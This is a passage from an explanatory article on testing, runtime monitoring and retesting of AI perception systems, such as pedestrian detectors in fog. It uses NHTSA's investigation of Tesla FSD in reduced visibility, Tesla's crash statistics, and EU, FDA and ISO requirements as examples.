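The obvious response to a failed gate is to improve the model and test it again. The retest has to cover every condition, because a change that helps in one can do harm in another, as noise training did in fog. It also needs new images, because the developers may have fitted the model to the old ones. Even with new images, repeated testing makes a lucky pass more likely. If a detector exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each test, it has a 23% chance of passing at least one of five tests, each with new images. The evaluator should limit the number of attempts in advance or make each successive test stricter.

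Another option is to narrow the operating domain. This is easiest when software can check the limit. A medical image file usually records the scanner's make, so a program can refuse images from scanners on which the model failed. A car has no such label for fog, and a sentence in the owner's manual won't stop a driver from using the system in it. The carmaker needs a way to measure visibility and a safe response when the weather takes the car outside the domain.

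A carmaker can sometimes narrow the domain by lowering the car's speed instead of switching the system off. A car travelling at 70 km/h needs about 27 metres to stop on a dry road once it is braking hard, but only about 9 metres at 40 km/h. A detector that finds pedestrians too late at the higher speed may find them in time at the lower one. The carmaker would then have to test it at 40 km/h in fog.

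A second sensor can help a great deal if it fails on different occasions from the first. Suppose the camera misses 3% of pedestrians in fog and a thermal sensor misses 10%. If their misses are independent, both miss the same person 0.3% of the time, which is within the 0.5% limit. But if the thermal sensor misses half of the people the camera misses, the combined rate is 1.5%. The carmaker can't tell from the sensors' separate scores which figure is right, so it has to test them together. It also has to test for false braking again, because a second sensor can cause more false alarms.

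A human can serve as the backup instead. This works best when the person does the task anyway, like a radiologist who reads each scan before seeing the software's answer. It works less well when the person has to wait for a rare failure. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) analysed crashes involving Autopilot, an earlier Tesla driver-assistance system. It identified 211 in which the front of the car struck a vehicle or obstacle in its path, and associated this type of crash with disengaged drivers in situations that Autopilot couldn't handle.

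### What a runtime monitor has to achieve

A runtime monitor detects when a system in use has entered a condition it cannot handle, then slows the car, blocks the task or hands control to a person.

Suppose the carmaker adds one to detector A, which finds 95% of pedestrians outside fog but only 40% in it, and compares the result with detector B, which finds 88% everywhere. As before, 2% of encounters are in fog and a miss there does 100 times as much harm. If the monitor recognises a share $m$ of the foggy encounters and the driver then avoids every pedestrian, A's expected cost is

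$$\text{Cost}_A = 0.049 + 1.2\,(1 - m)$$

B's expected harm is 0.3576, so A is better only when $m$ is greater than about 0.74. This threshold depends heavily on the harm ratio. If a miss in fog were only ten times as bad, the monitor would need to recognise 23% of foggy encounters for A to be better.

But drivers miss pedestrians in fog too, especially when they have just taken control. The table shows how these misses change the requirement when the harm ratio is 100.

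| Pedestrians the driver misses after taking over (%) | Foggy encounters the monitor must catch for A to beat B (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 74 |
| 5 | 81 |
| 10 | 89 |
| 15 | 99 |
| 16 or more | Even a perfect monitor isn't enough |

The 74% figure also depends on the assumption that A does no worse in the fog that the monitor misses than in the fog that it catches. That assumption is optimistic if the monitor and the detector use the same encoder, because the same conditions may cause both to fail. If A missed every pedestrian in the foggy encounters that the monitor missed, the monitor would have to catch 85% of foggy encounters, even with a perfect driver. The carmaker should therefore measure both how often the monitor recognises fog and how many of the detector's misses it catches.

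Beating B is also a much lower standard than passing the gate. Even with a perfect driver, A would need a monitor that catches more than 99% of foggy encounters to cut its misses to 0.5%. The new detector, which misses 3% in fog, would need one that catches about 83%. So a monitor is a more realistic remedy for a detector that narrowly fails than for one that fails badly.

False alarms limit how sensitive the monitor can be. Suppose 200 of 10,000 encounters are foggy, and the monitor hands over to the driver in 90% of those and 5% of the rest. It would hand over 180 times in fog and 490 times elsewhere, so 73% of its warnings would be false alarms. Drivers may learn to ignore warnings that are usually false.

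A warning also has to come early. At 70 km/h, a car covers 58 metres in the three seconds a driver might need to take over, then needs another 27 metres to stop. If visibility is 50 metres, a warning that comes when a pedestrian appears is too late, so the monitor has to detect the fog itself, before anyone is in danger.

For the same reason, the monitor shouldn't rely only on the detector's answers and confidence, which can look normal when the detector is wrong. It is safer to use evidence about the image or the weather, such as contrast at a known distance or readings from a separate visibility sensor.

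### The Tesla investigation

US regulators are investigating this kind of component in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, accelerates and brakes under a human driver's supervision and relies on cameras to see the road. On October 17, 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the cars killed a pedestrian, and another crash involved a reported injury, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024).

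On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded its inquiry into FSD collisions in reduced visibility to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage that can lead to a recall. The inquiry now covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes. NHTSA plans to examine six more incidents that may be related, which its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists by number.

The agency has also made the alleged defect more specific. In 2024 it described a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. It now alleges that FSD's "degradation detection system", the runtime monitor, fails to detect that the cameras' view has deteriorated and to warn the driver appropriately. The agency is still investigating.

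Tesla introduced the monitor in mid-2021, when it began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. According to NHTSA's closing summary of the first inquiry (2026), Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

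Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Tesla also told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, which the agency believes may have led to under-reporting.

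NHTSA then asked Tesla for the kind of evidence that a per-shift report contains. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated July 2, requests the maximum distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects. NHTSA wants these separately for clear and well-lit conditions, fog, smoke, and glare or direct sunlight, along with the accuracy of FSD's measurements of relative speed. Where a condition varies in severity, Tesla must state the severity to which each figure applies, such as the density of the fog. If Tesla has no such measurements, it must explain how it expects performance to differ from clear conditions, and why.

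Other questions in the letter concern the monitor:

- Which conditions does it recognise while keeping FSD engaged, which make it hand over to the driver, and which can it not recognise at all?
- How much time passes between an obstruction coming into view, the system recognising it, the alert and the handover?
- How many correct detections, false alarms and misses did each version produce, and how many examples of fog, glare and dust were in its training and test data?
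- Why did a 2024 update change the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and remove its chime?

NHTSA also asks what Tesla gave up when it reduced unnecessary braking in poor visibility. Fewer false alarms can mean more missed hazards, and separate counts of each would show whether that happened.

The conditions in which FSD can operate are also in question. Tesla warns in its manual that low light, rain, snow, direct sun and fog can significantly degrade performance. But in its letter, the agency quotes a Tesla post saying that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and a post by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, saying that it "can operate in all conditions". The agency asks whether these statements match what the system can do. A driver who believes the posts has less reason to take over when visibility worsens.

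Tesla's answers were due on August 12. The agency extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of the 24 questions, including those on individual crashes and changes to the software (NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026)). The answer to the question about detection distances was still due on August 12. The agency has not announced a recall or a final finding.

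### What Tesla's average can and can't answer

Tesla's published safety case relies mainly on average collision rates. Tesla counted 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles driven with Full Self-Driving (FSD) in the United States and Canada, or one every 5.3 million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. Tesla considers FSD's benefits clear and says the most direct comparison is with manually driven Teslas, which use the same system for recording crashes.

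Such an average could barely change even if FSD were much more dangerous in poor visibility. Suppose 1% of those miles were in glare, fog or dust, and FSD had one major collision every 580,000 miles there, ten times the rate of one every 5.8 million miles in other conditions. The overall figure would still be one every 5.3 million. These rates are invented. Human drivers also crash more in fog, so a fair test would compare FSD with human drivers under the same conditions.

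Tesla separates its results by type of road. The next table gives major collisions in North America from January to October 2025, taken from *Article 39*, a collection of evidence Tesla prepared for European regulators. The manual figures are for Teslas with active safety features. The shares of miles and the totals are calculated from the published counts.

| Road type | Share of FSD miles (%) | Share of manual miles (%) | FSD collisions per million miles | Manual collisions per million miles |
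|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63 | 46 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Arterial | 11 | 10 | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Urban collector | 22 | 33 | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| Local access | 4 | 11 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| All | 100 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.51 |

Overall, the collision rate was 61% lower with FSD than with manual driving. But people used FSD disproportionately on highways, where collisions are rarer with or without it. If the manual cars had driven the same mix of roads, the difference would have been 49%. FSD still had the lower rate on every type of road, so the breakdown supports Tesla's claim but shows a smaller difference.

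No similar correction is possible for fog. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet studies don't control for weather, road surface, lighting or traffic density, and that these may influence when drivers use FSD. If drivers switch FSD off when fog sets in, its record looks better. The figures also describe FSD and a supervising driver together, so they include drives in which the driver corrected a failure.

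Tesla's tests on fixed routes in six European cities come closer to what a release gate needs, because the company reports some results by weather and time of day. In the published results for rain, FSD passed 99.4% of 6,513 intersection tests, compared with 99.2% in all conditions. This is useful evidence about rain, but the investigation largely excludes ordinary rain and darkness because wipers and headlights can deal with them.

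A second European result is weaker evidence than it sounds. Tesla's engineering drivers drove about a million miles using FSD without a collision that the company attributed to the system. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features have about 0.28 major collisions per million miles in Europe, so an ordinary driver would have about a 75% chance of driving a million miles without one.

Critics have also attacked the averages themselves. In a June 2026 letter (Senator Markey's office, 2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal objected that Tesla compared its own airbag crashes with a broader category, US crashes in which a vehicle was towed, and compared new Teslas with a much older national fleet. In an earlier critique, *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman dismissed the company's report as "marketing puffery". Tesla replies that the towed-vehicle data are the closest available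 match, and that its conclusion doesn't depend on the national average.

The comparison within Tesla's fleet addresses those two objections. It doesn't address another point in the senators' letter, that Tesla counts a crash against FSD only if the system was active within the previous five seconds, while federal crash reporting uses 30 seconds. It also leaves out crashes that destroyed the equipment that would have reported them.

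Tesla could be right that FSD is safer on average and still have a monitor that fails in fog. Nine crashes may be very few for a system that has driven billions of miles, but nobody has published how many of those miles were in fog or glare, so the crash rate in those conditions can't be calculated. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reported that the regulator closed its inquiry into the remote-driving feature after software updates, citing the low frequency and severity of the incidents. None of those incidents involved a major crash, whereas the FSD crashes include a death.

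### What laws and standards require

The main rules for cars and medical devices differ in how much evidence they call for on separate conditions. None of the rules in the table sets a general minimum accuracy for fog or for a hospital's scanner.

| Text | Legal force | Evidence for separate conditions or groups | Who sets the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding, but postponed | Not explicitly required by this article | Developer, subject to assessment |
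| FDA guidance on AI devices | Recommendations | Results by patient subgroup, and by site or equipment where relevant | Developer proposes, FDA reviews |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary standard | Analysis and testing of conditions that can trigger a hazard | Developer |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification | Evidence that data and tests cover the intended conditions of use | Developer |

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. In the instructions for use, developers must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. They must also make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults in its surroundings, and guard against attacks such as inputs designed to fool the model. The article does not rule out a single average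 as the declared accuracy.

Other parts of the Act make a single average harder to defend. Article 9 requires developers to test against measures and thresholds they set beforehand. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy and robustness. Where appropriate, they must also describe performance for particular groups of people. The technical documentation must cover accuracy for the groups on whom the system is meant to be used. A developer who knows that a face recognition system fails in poor light must therefore disclose this, but the Act doesn't set a minimum accuracy for those conditions.

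These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as certain biometric and border-control systems. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, the date is August 2, 2028. Even then, Article 15 won't apply directly to cars, which fall under separate vehicle-approval law, but the EU has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under that law.

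The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is more explicit about subgroups. Its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends that developers report how a device performs across clinical sites and equipment, and in relevant subgroups, such as those defined by age, sex, race or disease severity. Its 2022 guidance on software that marks suspicious areas in radiology images also recommends separate results for factors such as the size and type of lesion. An evaluator following this advice would probably not have separated collapsed lungs with a chest drain from those without one unless someone had recognised that the drain was relevant.

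Among the standards for road vehicles, ISO 21448 (2022) fits the fog example best. It deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as low sun blinding a camera. Developers have to identify these triggering conditions, evaluate the risk, test the system in known hazardous scenarios and check for unknown ones. They also have to define acceptance criteria, but the standard doesn't supply the numbers. Possible remedies include improving the system, restricting its use and handing control to the driver.

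ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends this work to AI components. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the model from those for the vehicle, show that their datasets suit those requirements, and argue from evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. A carmaker could follow both documents and still set the detector's minimum performance in fog too low. An outside assessor should therefore check how the carmaker derived the minimum as well as whether the detector met it.

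### Retesting and monitoring in use

A release decision applies to one version of one system. New weights, a different camera, stronger image compression or a supplier's update to a shared encoder can change the results. After any such change, the evaluator should run the old and new versions on the same images and count new failures in each condition. The new version must also pass every gate on images that its developers haven't used.

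Tesla often uses "regressions" as a performance measure in its internal documents, and NHTSA has asked how the company defines the term and whether the definition has changed. The definition matters because a count of regressions across all driving could fall while the number in fog rises.

Some rules let developers clear changes in advance. The FDA can authorise a predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes the planned changes, the tests each must pass and their likely effects. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission. Under the EU AI Act, changes that the developer specified at the first assessment also don't need a new one, but other substantial modifications do. Because such a plan relies on its tests, it should include the original gates for every condition.

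To monitor crash rates in each driving condition once the model is in use, the carmaker has to record both crashes and miles driven in that condition, such as fog. US crash reports don't include this mileage, and Senator Markey's office has urged the regulator to require companies to disclose miles travelled and operating conditions.

Crashes are also too rare to be the only signal. Every month, the carmaker could review 600 randomly chosen encounters with pedestrians in fog, and suspend the system in fog if the detector missed eight or more. If the detector were exactly at the 0.5% limit, it would miss three on average, and the system would be suspended needlessly in about 1% of months. If an update raised the miss rate to 3%, the first monthly review would have a more than 99% chance of catching the problem. If the rate only doubled to 1%, the chance would be about 26% a month, so the carmaker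 should also track the total over several months.

Random choice matters because the most important failures are those that neither the detector nor the monitor noticed. Reviewers also can't rely on the car's own video, since fog may hide a pedestrian from them too. Fitting thermal sensors to a small part of the fleet would give them an independent record of who was there.
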